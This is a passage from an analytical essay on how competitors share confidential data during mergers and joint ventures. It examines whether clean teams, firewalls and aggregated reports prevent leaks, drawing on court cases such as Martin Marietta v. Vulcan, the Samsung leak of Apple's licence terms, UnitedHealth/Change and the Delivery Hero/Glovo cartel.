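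Some invented numbers can illustrate how a fine of this size compares with the possible gain from breaking the rules. Suppose an oil company faces a penalty of $5.68 million and puts its chance of being caught at one in ten, for an expected cost of about $570,000. If it sells 10,000 barrels a day, it sells 940,000 over the 94 days of the EP violation. It would earn back the expected penalty by charging an extra 60 cents a barrel, which isn't much if it knows what its rival charges. If it were certain to be caught, it would need an extra $6 a barrel. The chance of detection may therefore matter more than the size of the fine.

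That chance is hard to estimate, but American enforcement has been rare. BakerHostetler's *Rare FTC, DOJ Joint Gun-Jumping Action Results in Record Penalty* notes that the FTC hadn't taken part in a gun-jumping proceeding since 1999. The Department of Justice had brought the most recent one in August 2024, against Legends Hospitality, a venue manager that was buying its competitor ASM Global. Legends paid $3.5 million. Customers can't bring their own lawsuits over a breach of the waiting-period rule.

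Penalties also come late. Altice had owned SFR for almost two years when the French authority fined it, and PT Portugal for almost three when the Commission fined it. Verdun completed its purchase of EP in March 2022 and settled in January 2025. The executives all got the companies they wanted, although XCL and Verdun had to sell EP's Utah business because the FTC was concerned about the merger itself.

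A fine isn't the only consequence. Altice also had to hand over mailboxes and spend years answering questions. The settlement over EP restricts the companies' access to non-public information in future deals for ten years and requires each of them to appoint a compliance officer. Staff in sales, planning and acquisitions must certify every year that they understand the rules. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty From 2021 Deal*, the companies must also use a clean team agreement whenever they plan a deal with a competitor. These conditions might bother a group that grows by acquisition more than the fine does.

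In the EP case, the prospect of an investigation seems to have influenced the companies more than the fines did. They restarted the wells within days of realising that an investigation was coming, more than three years before they paid anything. A buyer whose merger is likely to get only a brief review therefore has less to fear.

### Why the public cases mislead

The four deals in the table are not a fair sample of mergers, so they are weak evidence that clean teams work or that trouble starts only when firms don't use one or ignore it. None of the four involved a properly run clean team that leaked, but the way the cases came to light explains much of that pattern.

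These companies all left evidence that others could find. Altice's executives visited PT Portugal in person, competing operators in France had grounds for suspicion, and XCL told EP's customers how much oil to expect. All the companies also put their requests and approvals in e-mails. A clean team member who lets slip a remembered price leaves no such evidence. Competitors would see an ordinary lost bid, and investigators would have no reason to investigate.

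Agencies also choose which cases to bring, and stopped wells and an e-mail approving a competitor's contract make a much stronger case than a suspicion about what somebody remembers. In the United States, the waiting-period rule also makes leaks harder to pursue, because a leak that transfers no control may not break it.

Even if no leak from a well-run clean team had ever become public, that would be weak evidence that leaks are rare. Suppose firms have run 1,000 such teams and each leak has a 1 per cent chance of becoming public. If 5 per cent of the teams leak, there are 50 leaks, and the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. If 0.5 per cent leak, there are 5 leaks, and the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. Silence is quite likely at either rate, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about which rate is correct.

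The answer depends almost entirely on how easy leaks are to detect. If each leak had a 20 per cent chance of coming out, the safer world, with 5 leaks, would still produce silence about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The leaky world, with 50, would do so about once in 70,000 tries (0.8⁵⁰), so silence would be excellent evidence for the safer world. For stopped wells, the chance of detection is probably closer to 20 per cent. For a remembered price, it seems much lower, and even 1 per cent might be too high.

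Similarly, the public knows about the possible leak from UnitedHealth's clean team only because Omnicare, a pharmacy company, sued and lawyers questioned the people involved under oath. Most mergers never go through a lawsuit like that.

The comparison between firms with and without clean teams is also weak because the firms probably differ in other ways. A company that hires good lawyers, trains its staff and sets up a clean team is probably more cautious in general than one whose chairman thinks it is normal to coordinate with a target. If the first company has fewer leaks, that caution may be part of the reason. Nobody is likely to run the experiment needed to separate the two effects, which would require a reliable count of leaks at similar companies in similar deals, some with clean teams and some without.

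The cases are more useful as evidence about who breaks the rules. In the French deals, the purchase agreement and OTL's legal manager pointed to safer channels, SFR's side warned about the announcement, and Numericable's own chief executive told the chairman to stop sending e-mails. This advice had little effect because everyone who gave it worked for somebody who wanted the deal to move faster. An outside monitor with the power to halt the exchange might have done better, especially if the monitor's fee didn't depend on the merger going through.

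Agencies could also look for leaks where nobody has complained. They could pick a few clean teams at random from collapsed mergers, interview the members and check whether the would-be buyer changed its bids to the target's customers. These checks would miss some misuse, and a changed bid can have innocent causes. But they could catch leaks that no competitor or journalist has reported, and give some idea of how often such leaks happen.

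## Whether authorised readers keep the data to its purpose

Altice's executives and Verdun's salesman read data that a clean team would have kept from them. But a firm can also misuse data it was allowed to read, as Martin Marietta did in 2011 when it used what it had learned in friendly merger talks with Vulcan to prepare a hostile bid. Data can also reach the wrong people by accident, as happened at Samsung after its lawyers missed a redaction in an expert report. Judges in the Martin Marietta and Samsung disputes studied the internal e-mails, so the records are unusually detailed about what people did with the information.

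### What Vulcan shared and who read it

Vulcan and Martin Marietta are the largest and second-largest American producers of aggregates, the crushed rock used in roads and buildings. Their chief executives began discussing a merger in April 2010. Martin Marietta's chief executive, Ward Nye, was especially anxious about secrecy, because a European company had recently made a hostile bid for his firm after joint venture talks failed. Strine (2012), then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, decided *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company* after a trial. He concluded that Nye would have stopped the talks immediately if he had suspected that Vulcan might use them for a hostile bid.

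The companies signed two agreements in May 2010. The first, a two-year non-disclosure agreement, let each side use the other's information, and any analysis based on it, only to evaluate a "business combination transaction between" them. Martin Marietta's own general counsel had proposed the word "between" in place of the looser "involving". The second agreement covered the lawyers' joint work on antitrust and had no end date. Neither agreement contained a *standstill*, a clause that forbids a hostile bid outright.

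The companies' outside lawyers met twice that month to work out which quarries the government might force a merged company to sell. Vulcan's lawyers brought maps showing how much each of its sites produced. They also shared their opinion of the risk in each area and revealed that a forced sale in one market would be a significant problem for Vulcan. Martin Marietta's lawyers held back similar information about their client.

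Meanwhile, the finance chiefs tried to estimate how much a merged company would save. Martin Marietta's finance chief, Anne Lloyd, was working with a figure of about $200 million a year and thought Vulcan was sharing too little. At a meeting on 8 March 2011, Vulcan gave her its staff numbers by function and facility, revenue figures, and details of new business software that the merged company could use. Lloyd told her bankers that the staff numbers had "stunned" her, and she wrote a memo that put the possible savings at $240 million to $300 million a year. Three days after the meeting, Nye sent the board a version of the memo that endorsed the $300 million figure.

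Martin Marietta's chief executive, finance chief, directors and bankers therefore had the information, and its public relations advisers later received some of it. Strine noted that the company had not tried to use a clean team, probably because it couldn't exclude Nye and Lloyd. He found that the company had breached two confidentiality agreements, but the case doesn't show a clean team failing.

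### How the court inferred use

When the talks began, Martin Marietta assumed that Vulcan would buy it at a premium. By March 2011 Vulcan's shares had fallen by 21 per cent and Martin Marietta's by only 10 per cent, so Martin Marietta could consider buying Vulcan with its own shares. It would have to convince its shareholders that the savings justified the price. Strine pointed out that an extra $100 million a year in savings comes to $1 billion over ten years. Two days after Lloyd's meeting, Martin Marietta's chairman wrote to her that with the higher savings and a smaller premium, an acquisition "may work".

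Vulcan ended the talks in June. On 12 December Martin Marietta offered Vulcan's shareholders half a Martin Marietta share for each of theirs, about 18 per cent more than the previous month's share prices implied. It also tried to replace four of Vulcan's directors at the annual meeting on 1 June 2012. At trial, it insisted it had based the bid on public information and its own knowledge.

Strine rejected this account. Martin Marietta's estimate of the savings had risen by half right after the March meeting, and he saw no logical explanation for the jump other than that meeting. The chairman testified that he had always put the savings at $250 million or more, but he had never written this down. In a memo to the board, Nye attributed the new figure to what Lloyd had learned from Vulcan. Martin Marietta's lawyers denied that Nye had meant to mislead his directors, and Strine accepted this and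 concluded that the memo was true.

Martin Marietta's efforts to put the information aside also counted against it. The minutes of its August 2011 board meeting recorded that the savings estimates came from "publicly available information", and Strine thought the odd wording was deliberate. Later that month, the general counsel asked colleagues for any documents that came from Vulcan and kept them in a box in her office. The box contained none of Nye's documents, and nobody seems to have remembered the board memo. In November a banker sent a colleague a spreadsheet from the March meeting and warned that they probably shouldn't use it. The colleague read it while preparing a presentation for Martin Marietta.

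Lloyd and the bankers found a way to reach a similar figure without Vulcan's data, but in Strine's view they were working backwards from a number they already believed. This kind of misuse is hard to prevent. If someone at Alder knows that Birch pays $415 a tonne for caustic soda, he can try public statistics until one gives about $415. All of his sources would be public, but without Birch's data he wouldn't have known which answer to trust.

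The lawyers' conduct is more worrying for clean teams, because almost everyone would let outside antitrust lawyers into one. Martin Marietta's law firm, McDermott, updated its antitrust analysis for the hostile bid in late 2011. The lead lawyer testified that he had told his team to start afresh and ignore the joint work with Vulcan's lawyers, and the team did draw new maps. But he hadn't told anyone to put away the 2010 files, and e-mails show his colleagues were reading them. McDermott had rated one market as high-risk before it met Vulcan's lawyers. The day after a meeting with them, a McDermott lawyer suggested moving that market to low-risk, and in November 2011 the firm left it off the list of markets at risk.

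Strine found this evidence less clear than the evidence about the savings, though he still thought it suggested that the information had been used. "Once things are learned and done, it is difficult to unlearn and undo them," he wrote. He also said that he wasn't questioning anyone's "subjective honesty". The lawyers may well have believed that they were following their instructions.

A clean team would have kept the staff numbers from Nye and Lloyd, but it might not have prevented the bid. The bid was attractive because of one total, $300 million a year, and clean teams normally send totals to the board. If Birch turned down the merger, the savings estimate would help Alder's directors decide whether to make a hostile bid. To protect itself, Birch also needs a clear limit on what Alder may use the report for, or a standstill agreement.

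### Why Vulcan got a delay instead of damages

Strine barred Martin Marietta for four months from pursuing its offer, contesting the board election or taking any other step to gain control of Vulcan. The non-disclosure agreement stated that money wouldn't be a sufficient remedy for a breach, and Delaware courts generally respect such clauses. The bid had also weakened Vulcan's bargaining position and distracted its employees, and Strine thought this harm would be difficult or impossible to measure.

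Vulcan had asked for four months, slightly less than the time between the launch of the bid and 3 May 2012, when the non-disclosure agreement expired. The order thus gave Vulcan back most of the protected time it had lost and made Martin Marietta miss the annual meeting in June. Strine added that one could argue for a longer ban, partly because the lawyers' agreement never expired.

Martin Marietta dropped the bid and appealed. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order, for reasons Jacobs (2012) explained in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company*. By then Martin Marietta no longer disputed that it had used Vulcan's information, but argued that the agreements allowed it to. The judges found that it had broken the limits on use and disclosure in the lawyers' agreement, and the limits on disclosure in the non-disclosure agreement. Its public filings had revealed, among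 other things, what Vulcan's chief executive thought the savings would be.

The judges didn't decide whether the non-disclosure agreement's limit on use also ruled out a hostile bid. It is therefore safer for a seller to specify a "negotiated" transaction, as the New York City Bar Association suggests, than to rely on the word "between". Jacobs also stressed that an ordinary confidentiality agreement doesn't stop a hostile bid by a firm that doesn't use the secret information. Without a standstill, the target has to prove that the bidder used or disclosed the information, and most targets won't find evidence as helpful as Lloyd's memo.

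### How Apple's licence terms reached Samsung's staff

Apple sued Samsung in California over patents and product designs, and both sides had to hand over confidential documents. A protective order made the terms of Apple's patent licences "attorneys' eyes only". A report by Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, discussed several of those licences, including Apple's agreements with Nokia and Ericsson. Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, wanted to share the report with Samsung, so it had to black out the licence terms first.

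According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014), a junior lawyer working late one night missed some of them. On 24 March 2012 the firm posted the report on a file server and e-mailed instructions for opening it to more than 90 Samsung employees. The file apparently stayed on the server for less than ten days, but Samsung's staff downloaded it and passed it on within two days. More than 200 people received it without authorisation. One of the first was Seungho Ahn, an executive who later negotiated with Nokia. Taking part in competitive decision-making of this kind usually disqualifies a reader.

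Quinn Emanuel missed several chances to contain the leak. In December 2012 a senior lawyer sent the same report to Daniel Shim, one of Samsung's in-house lawyers. The junior lawyer noticed the error and immediately told the senior lawyer and a partner. The senior lawyer asked Shim to delete the e-mail, but nobody checked who else had the report, and nobody told Apple or Nokia, although the protective order required immediate notice to Apple. Two weeks later, the firm sent Shim a corrected copy that still revealed some of Apple's terms with Ericsson. The e-mail chain sent with it showed where to find the secret terms in the old version. When Shim sent the faulty version back to the firm the following May, the firm did nothing.

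The leak came to light at a meeting on 4 June 2013, when Nokia asked Samsung for a licence fee that Samsung's team thought far too high. Nokia's negotiator said that Ahn responded by reciting the terms of Nokia's licence with Apple. According to the negotiator, Ahn said he had learned them from his lawyers and that "all information leaks". Ahn later claimed that he had estimated the figure from public information and had only pretended to be certain.

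Nokia complained to the court on 1 July. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015), Quinn Emanuel confirmed the leak to Nokia on 16 July and told Apple's outside lawyers on 1 August. Samsung's side didn't let those lawyers inform Apple until 4 August, more than 16 months after the first e-mail to Samsung's staff.

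The magistrate judge, Grewal, reviewed over 20,000 pages of documents and transcripts of more than 50 hours of testimony, and was still not persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations. A lawyer had sworn that Ericsson itself told Samsung the terms of its licence with Apple, and nobody contradicted him. For Nokia's terms, Samsung pointed to news reports, Ahn's guess and a law firm's memo based on public filings. Grewal found each of these explanations weak, but together they left him with too much doubt to find that Samsung had used the report.

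He was less willing to believe Shim. In June 2012 Shim had picked out Nokia's terms from a different spreadsheet, which listed Apple's licences without the other companies' names, and sent them to a colleague. Shim first testified that he couldn't remember why. Six days later, he swore that he had recognised Nokia's entry because it was the only one in euros. Grewal didn't believe Shim's claim that he had never used the leaked report. Even if Shim was telling the truth about the euros, leaving out the names had not hidden Nokia from someone who knew the industry.

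Grewal punished the hundreds of later disclosures and the failure to warn Apple, but not the missed redaction, which he considered an honest mistake. He thought a second check would have caught it, but Quinn Emanuel had none. He held Samsung equally responsible, because its staff routinely passed litigation documents around the company. Samsung and the firm had to pay about $1.15 million to Nokia and $890,000 to Apple to cover their costs of pursuing the breach. Grewal rejected harsher penalties that Apple and Nokia had proposed, such as a ten-year ban on representing anyone against Nokia, because they hadn't shown that the leak had affected a negotiation or a lawsuit.

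Strine could infer that Martin Marietta had used Vulcan's data because the company had put its estimate in writing both before and after it saw the data. In the Samsung case, nobody had a record of what Ahn believed about Nokia's licence before March 2012. Firms could easily create such a record. Before a clean team starts work, each firm could give outside counsel a sealed list of its best guesses about the facts it will learn. Suppose Alder guessed that Birch paid between $390 and $440 for caustic soda, and after the merger collapsed it bid as if it knew the figure was $415. Birch could show a judge the list as evidence that Alder had used its data. The list would also protect Alder if it had guessed $415 from the start.

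### What a court can do once people know

A court can make people who misused the data pay or delete their copies, and it can delay what they are doing or bar them from certain work, but it can't make them forget the data. Deletion is also unreliable when nobody knows how many copies exist. Quinn Emanuel should have realised this when it asked Shim to delete a single e-mail.

Delay is the closest remedy to making someone forget the data, because most commercial data lose value with time. Delay worked for Vulcan partly because a takeover bid is public and takes months to complete. Vulcan learned of the bid on the day it began, and Strine ruled less than five months later, before the shareholders had voted. But most competitive misuse is over before anyone notices it. If Alder used Birch's price to win Hill Dairy's contract in March, an order in August would come too late to save that sale.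 The court could ban Alder from bidding for dairies' contracts, but that would harm the dairies, the customers antitrust law is supposed to protect, because they would have one fewer supplier to choose from.

The $2 million that Apple and Nokia received covered the cost of proving the breach and didn't depend on what the information was worth. In a hypothetical case, a company that used its knowledge of Apple's terms to negotiate 1 per cent off a $500 million licence would save $5 million, more than twice what Samsung and its lawyers had to pay. As with the merger fines, a company might accept that cost if it expected to gain more from the data.

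Earlier notice might have helped Nokia more than a larger penalty. If Quinn Emanuel had warned Nokia in December 2012, the company would have had more than five months before the June meeting to ask the court to bar anyone who had received the report from the negotiations. A clean team agreement should therefore require a firm to report a leak within a day or two, and should punish failing to report it more severely than the leak itself, so that whoever discovers the leak has a reason to disclose it.

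### Whether restrictions and discipline deter misuse

Courts may rarely be needed to prevent deliberate misuse. A clean team member who has to stay out of pricing jobs for a year has little opportunity to use what she read, and a lawyer who leaks a secret risks her reputation and perhaps her licence. Grewal treated his public findings of wrongdoing as part of the penalty, and a law firm that depends on its clients' trust may fear them more than the bill. The risk of professional harm seems less reliable at making lawyers act on a mistake. The junior lawyer who reported the error behaved as professional training is meant to ensure, but the two more senior lawyers he told did almost nothing, although they had at least as much to lose.

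Threats work only on people who know they are about to break a rule. The junior lawyer didn't know he had missed a redaction, and McDermott's lawyers may have thought they were ignoring Vulcan's information. Stricter discipline would probably have changed little in either case.

Keeping people out of later decisions works even if they aren't aware of what they remember. If Martin Marietta had given the hostile bid to antitrust lawyers who had never met Vulcan's, and McDermott had locked away its old files, the new team would have had no confidential information to set aside. This would have cost more, since the new lawyers would have had to study every market from the beginning. It also wouldn't have worked for Nye, because a chief executive can hardly stay out of a decision to buy his largest competitor, so he had to be kept away from the data in the first place.

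Neither case tested a cooling-off period, and a restriction that works doesn't lead to a lawsuit, so the claim that these measures prevent most misuse is plausible but unverified. Random checks on clean teams could help test that claim if only some of the agreements kept members out of pricing jobs. Until somebody does that, a firm that shares its prices with a competitor should probably rely more on keeping the readers away from later bids than on the threat of punishment.

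## Whether firewalls hold between firms that stay rivals

If a merger fails, the buyer can keep its clean team away from later bids for about a year, and by then much of what the members remember is out of date. But when rivals own a joint venture together, they keep competing and the venture produces new sensitive information every month, so the barrier between them has to last as long as the venture does.

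Suppose Alder and Birch drop their merger and build a plant together instead. The plant makes a detergent base, which each firm finishes, prices and sells under its own name. The plant's manager needs to know how much each parent will order next month. If Alder's orders jump in March, she can guess that Alder has won a large customer. Birch's head of sales would like to know that too, because he may still have time to make the customer a better offer.

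### How a lasting barrier differs from a clean team

A plant that two rivals own jointly and run for twenty years needs its own staff, who report to the plant's manager, use the plant's own computers and earn no bonus tied to either parent's sales. Each parent sends its orders to the plant and never sees the other's.

The parents will probably still want to lend the plant some of their engineers. If each parent lends two and replaces them every two years, 40 engineers will have worked there after twenty years, and most will have gone back to a parent with some memory of the other parent's orders. Lending engineers for five years instead would cut the number to 16. The parents could also keep returning engineers out of pricing and sales for a year, as after a failed merger. Moving engineers to the plant permanently would be safer still, but good engineers may not want to give up their careers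 at Alder.

The venture's board is harder to protect, because its directors are likely to be senior people at the parents. Suppose the plant can make 1,250 tonnes a month and the forecast in the board papers is 1,000. Alder's directors know that Alder has ordered 600, so they can work out that Birch, the only other customer, has ordered 400. Birch's directors can work out Alder's order in the same way. If the forecast were instead that the plant will run 70 to 90 per cent full, Alder's directors could work out only that Birch has ordered between 275 and 525 tonnes. But a director who has to vote on a $10 million extension might reasonably want a more precise forecast. An independent engineer could study both parents' plans and recommend a size for the extension, though the recommendation would also reveal something about Birch's plans.

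Somebody also has to keep the barrier up to date, because people at the plant change jobs, new managers arrive and old permissions stay switched on. A standing monitor could review the access list every few months, approve the board papers and check what returning engineers are working on. Both parents should pay the monitor for a fixed term, so that neither can dismiss her over an unwelcome report.

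### Six drug makers and their spare capacity

Rivals can avoid much of this structure if they share very little. In July 2020 six drug makers, Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK, wanted to compare their manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 treatments. Each was developing monoclonal antibodies, which are copies of natural proteins that can target a virus. Living cells produce them in steel tanks of 5,000 to 20,000 litres. Few plants worldwide could make them at industrial scale, and preparing a plant for a particular antibody can take several months.

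Nobody knew which COVID-19 treatments would work, and the maker of a successful one might need tanks that a competitor had set aside for one that failed. In 2019, American sales of monoclonal antibodies for all diseases came to about 53 million doses. A low estimate of the demand for a COVID-19 treatment was another 25 million, more than any single manufacturer could have supplied.

Barnett (2020), in *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*, asked the Department of Justice on the companies' behalf whether it would object to them sharing technical details of their plants and processes, when plants would be free, and the sources and amounts of raw materials available. The companies promised not to discuss costs, the prices of treatments or their dealings with customers. Each company would decide independently whether to invest in more capacity, and the exchange would end when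 the crisis no longer required it.

Delrahim (2020), then head of the Department's Antitrust Division, replied eight days later that it did not intend to challenge the plan. Barnett's list included each company's "total potential capacity", which Delrahim read more narrowly, as only the capacity that the company had independently decided it might offer for COVID-19. Some of the six also competed in treatments for other diseases, such as asthma and leukaemia. If a company has 100,000 litres of tanks and offers 30,000, a competitor that knows both figures can work out that 70,000 litres remain for its other medicines, while one that knows only the amount offered learns much less.

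The purpose of the exchange also reassured Delrahim. Competitors who share capacity figures can use them to restrict output together, but these companies wanted to produce more. He said he would be concerned if they jointly moved capacity away from other medicines to raise prices.

These safeguards limit what the companies share, what they may use it for and how long they may share it. Neither letter mentions separate staff, a firewall inside each company or a monitor, so an employee who received a competitor's figures could also have planned her own company's asthma drugs. That overlap is probably acceptable for data about spare tanks, but it wouldn't be for customer prices.

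The letter can't show whether the safeguards worked. Delrahim was assessing a plan that was already partly under way, and he relied largely on the companies' own account of it. He also acknowledged that the expedited review was less thorough than usual, and his answer was valid for only a year.

### UnitedHealth and its rivals' insurance claims

A company that processes its competitors' records as its business can't limit the data in this way. In January 2021 UnitedHealth agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change ran the largest American clearinghouse for medical claims, an electronic exchange that carries bills from doctors and hospitals to insurers. Just over half of all commercial claims passed through it. UnitedHealth also owned the country's largest commercial health insurer, so after the purchase another part of the group would handle the records of that insurer's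 rivals.

Claims can show which employers have the healthiest staff, and therefore which ones an insurer might want as customers. A processed claim can also show the discount the insurer negotiated with a hospital and the rules it uses to reject bills. Change had the right to reuse about half of the data it carried, within the limits of its contracts and the law.

The Department of Justice sued to block the purchase. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the department after a trial of more than two weeks. His opinion in *United States v. UnitedHealth Group* (2022) examines in unusual detail whether a firewall can hold when its owner would profit from a leak.

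The government's case rested on incentives. It argued that a corporate group tries to maximise its total profit, so UnitedHealth would accept some loss at Change if its insurer gained more. Gautam Gowrisankaran, an economist who testified for the government, thought the loss would be "negligible", because customers would never find out about the misuse and so have no reason to leave. The government added that UnitedHealth could amend or repeal its own firewall policy. It also argued that rival insurers would invest less in new ideas if they merely expected UnitedHealth to copy those ideas, so even a firewall that worked might not prevent the harm.

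In response, UnitedHealth cited its rules and its record. Since 2007, it had prohibited its businesses from sharing competitors' sensitive information. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, it issued a more detailed policy for Change and for Optum Insight, the part of UnitedHealth that Change would join. The policy bars employees from disclosing an outside customer's sensitive data to a UnitedHealth business that competes with that customer, or using the data to benefit such a business. Employees may open the data only if their job requires it. UnitedHealth must also store the data separately from its other records, in locations that staff of the competing business can't access.

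Optum Insight already served around 220 of the 230 insurers in the United States, including the main competitors of UnitedHealth's own insurer. UnitedHealth's chief privacy officer testified that he knew of no case in which the insurer's employees had opened those customers' data. He thought many people would resign if the company told them to share the data. Optum as a whole earned about $63 billion a year in revenue from outside customers, and executives testified that misuse would put all of that revenue at risk. Customers could also typically audit Optum's protections under their contracts.

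Nichols accepted that UnitedHealth had some incentive to use its rivals' data, but found that its incentive to protect them was stronger. He reasoned that the government could be right only if the company changed its whole strategy, broke or repealed its policies, ignored its contracts and gave up a lot of money. He said it was "theoretically true" that the company could repeal its policies, but he didn't treat that as evidence that it would. He also dismissed Gowrisankaran's argument about detection as speculation. No rival insurer testified against the firewalls, and employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem said that the merger wouldn't stop them from innovating.

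The judge allowed UnitedHealth to buy Change on condition that it sell Change's claims-checking software, which competed with UnitedHealth's own. The Associated Press' *Judge outlines holes in DOJ suit to stop UnitedHealth deal* (2022) quotes the Justice Department's antitrust chief as saying that the Department would "respectfully disagree" with the decision.

Nichols had good reason to rule this way, because the government had to prove that harm was likely and brought little evidence beyond its experts. But Gowrisankaran's argument about detection matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a firewall. If discovered misuse cost Optum a year's profit on its outside business, the loss would be $6.3 billion at an assumed margin of 10 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss would be $630 million, and a better view of Cigna's discounts would hardly be worth the risk.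 With a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss would be only $6.3 million, which UnitedHealth might well recover from a few large customers.

We can't tell from the executives' testimony which of these chances is closer to the truth, since the executives might not have heard about a quiet leak. But using millions of claims systematically would require analysts, software and storage, all of which leave traces and witnesses. A firewall therefore seems more reliable against such a project than against one manager mentioning a rival's discount to another manager. The audit rights may be worth more than the promises, because customers can use them to look for misuse themselves. Nichols mentions these rights only briefly and cites no audit results.

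UnitedHealth's past conduct is also an imperfect guide to what it would do with Change's data. Nichols called Optum's history a natural experiment because Optum had already held similar data without any known misuse. But Optum largely lacked the right to reuse those data, while Change's rights were much wider. Nichols also noted that the government's expert hadn't measured how much of Change's data would be new to Optum, so neither side showed how much the temptation to misuse data would grow. In the Omnicare case, another judge found that UnitedHealth had apparently failed to enforce its own separation scrupulously. That was in 2005, before the 2007 policy, and it concerned a merger partner's data rather than a customer's.

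### Delivery Hero and Glovo

Optum's customers wanted the firewall to hold and could take their business elsewhere if it didn't. But two competitors who would both gain from a leak have no reason to complain about it. In July 2018, the German food delivery company Delivery Hero bought a stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025) puts the stake at 16 per cent, which was too small to give Delivery Hero control.

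The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) describes how quickly the relationship became a cartel. The shareholders' agreements included clauses that in practice stopped the companies from hiring each other's key staff. By September 2018 they were exchanging current and planned prices, costs, capacity, strategy and sales forecasts. In October they agreed not to recruit any of each other's employees, though this didn't cover delivery riders.

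From January 2020, Delivery Hero and Glovo also divided up countries. Neither entered a country where the other was already present, and they coordinated which of them would enter new ones. They bought and sold businesses to remove the remaining overlaps. The cartel ended in July 2022, when Delivery Hero took control of Glovo.

The exchanges slowed for about a year from December 2018. The Commission attributes this mainly to a disagreement about where each company should expand and doesn't mention any safeguard.

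According to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Food for thought* (2025), Delivery Hero appears to have obtained sensitive information through its seat on Glovo's board. The news agency MIA reports in *EU Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for cartel* that information also passed by e-mail and in messaging groups. Filtering the board papers would have helped with what passed through the board seat, but not with what passed in group chats. To detect that, a monitor would have needed access to the messages or a tip from a group member.

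The stake also gave Delivery Hero less reason to compete. If it won an order worth €1 of profit to Glovo, it lost 16 cents through its 16 per cent stake. Parents of a joint venture can also have less reason to compete, because a sale that one wins from the other may reduce the profits they share. In such cases both sides may be happy to let the firewall fail, which would harm their customers.

The Commission fined Delivery Hero €223.3 million and Glovo €105.7 million. Both admitted taking part and received a 10 per cent reduction for settling. The fines also cover the hiring agreements and the division of markets, so they don't show how large the fine for exchanging information alone would have been. The Commission began its case after several sources in the market came forward. It carried out its first inspections in June and July 2022, about four years after the conduct started.

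The Commission stressed that it is legal to own part of a competitor. Fortune (2025) quotes the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, as saying that the case mattered because an "anticompetitive use" of the stake had made the cartel easier. The companies apparently had no firewall, so the case provides little evidence about how well firewalls work. It is better evidence that a shareholder with a legitimate stake in a rival can start using it to learn the rival's prices within a few months if nobody polices the contact. A monitor for Alder and Birch's plant should therefore be able to report to the competition authorities as well as to the parents.

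### American guidance since 2024

American firms that want to design such a barrier now have less official advice than the drug makers had in 2020. Delrahim relied heavily on guidelines for collaborations among competitors that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2000. In them, the agencies advised that appropriate safeguards for sharing information make a collaboration less likely to lead to collusion. They also warned that firms might collude in a market outside the collaboration, so Delrahim considered the companies' asthma and cancer drugs.

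The FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 without replacing them. According to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, they only encouraged businesses to review the statutes and case law. The agencies began a joint inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that they accepted comments until 21 May.

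In July the agencies were still working on the update, according to *The Prompt* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby. In mid-November the Chamber was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation between AI companies required clearer guidance, so the agencies had apparently not published a replacement by then.

The withdrawal didn't change the law, and courts still apply the rule of reason to most exchanges of information. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia told the agencies that each collaboration should still be judged on its facts, with no exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They also named information sharing as an area that needs attention.

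Federal officials have been just as wary of an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with such an exemption "sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any leading AI laboratory that had a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The agencies distinguished such information from prices, costs, customers and plans, much as the drug makers did six years later.

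Companies can still ask the Department for a review letter like the one the drug makers received. But such a letter expresses only the Department's own intentions, and states can also sue, as New York and Minnesota did alongside the Department in the UnitedHealth case. The letter also covers only the conduct the companies describe. Alder and Birch could get a letter for the plant they plan to build, but they might need another to share a sales office later.

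## Whether an aggregated report can hide a single rival

Even when a clean team or firewall keeps the underlying data secret, someone outside it eventually receives a report that counsel has cleared. A computer that reads the data in place of people also has to release an answer. Whether the report or answer hides an individual firm depends largely on whether readers can calculate that firm's figures by combining the published figure with what they already know.

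Suppose Alder sells 600 units of a cleaning fluid at $100 each and Birch sells 400 at $90. A report to both firms gives only the average price, weighted by volume, which is $96. If Alder knows that the two firms sold 1,000 units between them, it can work out their combined revenue, subtract its own and divide the rest by Birch's 400 units:

(96 × 1,000 − 100 × 600) / 400 = 90

Alder can estimate Birch's price without knowing Birch's exact sales volume. If it guesses that Birch sells between 350 and 450 units, the same calculation puts Birch's price between $89.14 and $90.67. A pooled average of two firms' prices therefore doesn't hide either firm's price from the other, because each knows its own figures.

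Rounding helps a little. If the report rounded the average to the nearest $5, giving $95, Alder would know only that the true average lay between $92.50 and $97.50. Birch's price could then be anything from $81.25 to $93.75. But this protection comes entirely from making the figure less accurate, not from averaging.

### When three or more firms contribute

If a third supplier, Cedar, joins the pool, Alder can still subtract its own sales, but the remainder is Birch's and Cedar's combined sales. How well this hides Birch's sales depends on Cedar's size, since the remainder will be close to Birch's sales if Cedar is tiny.

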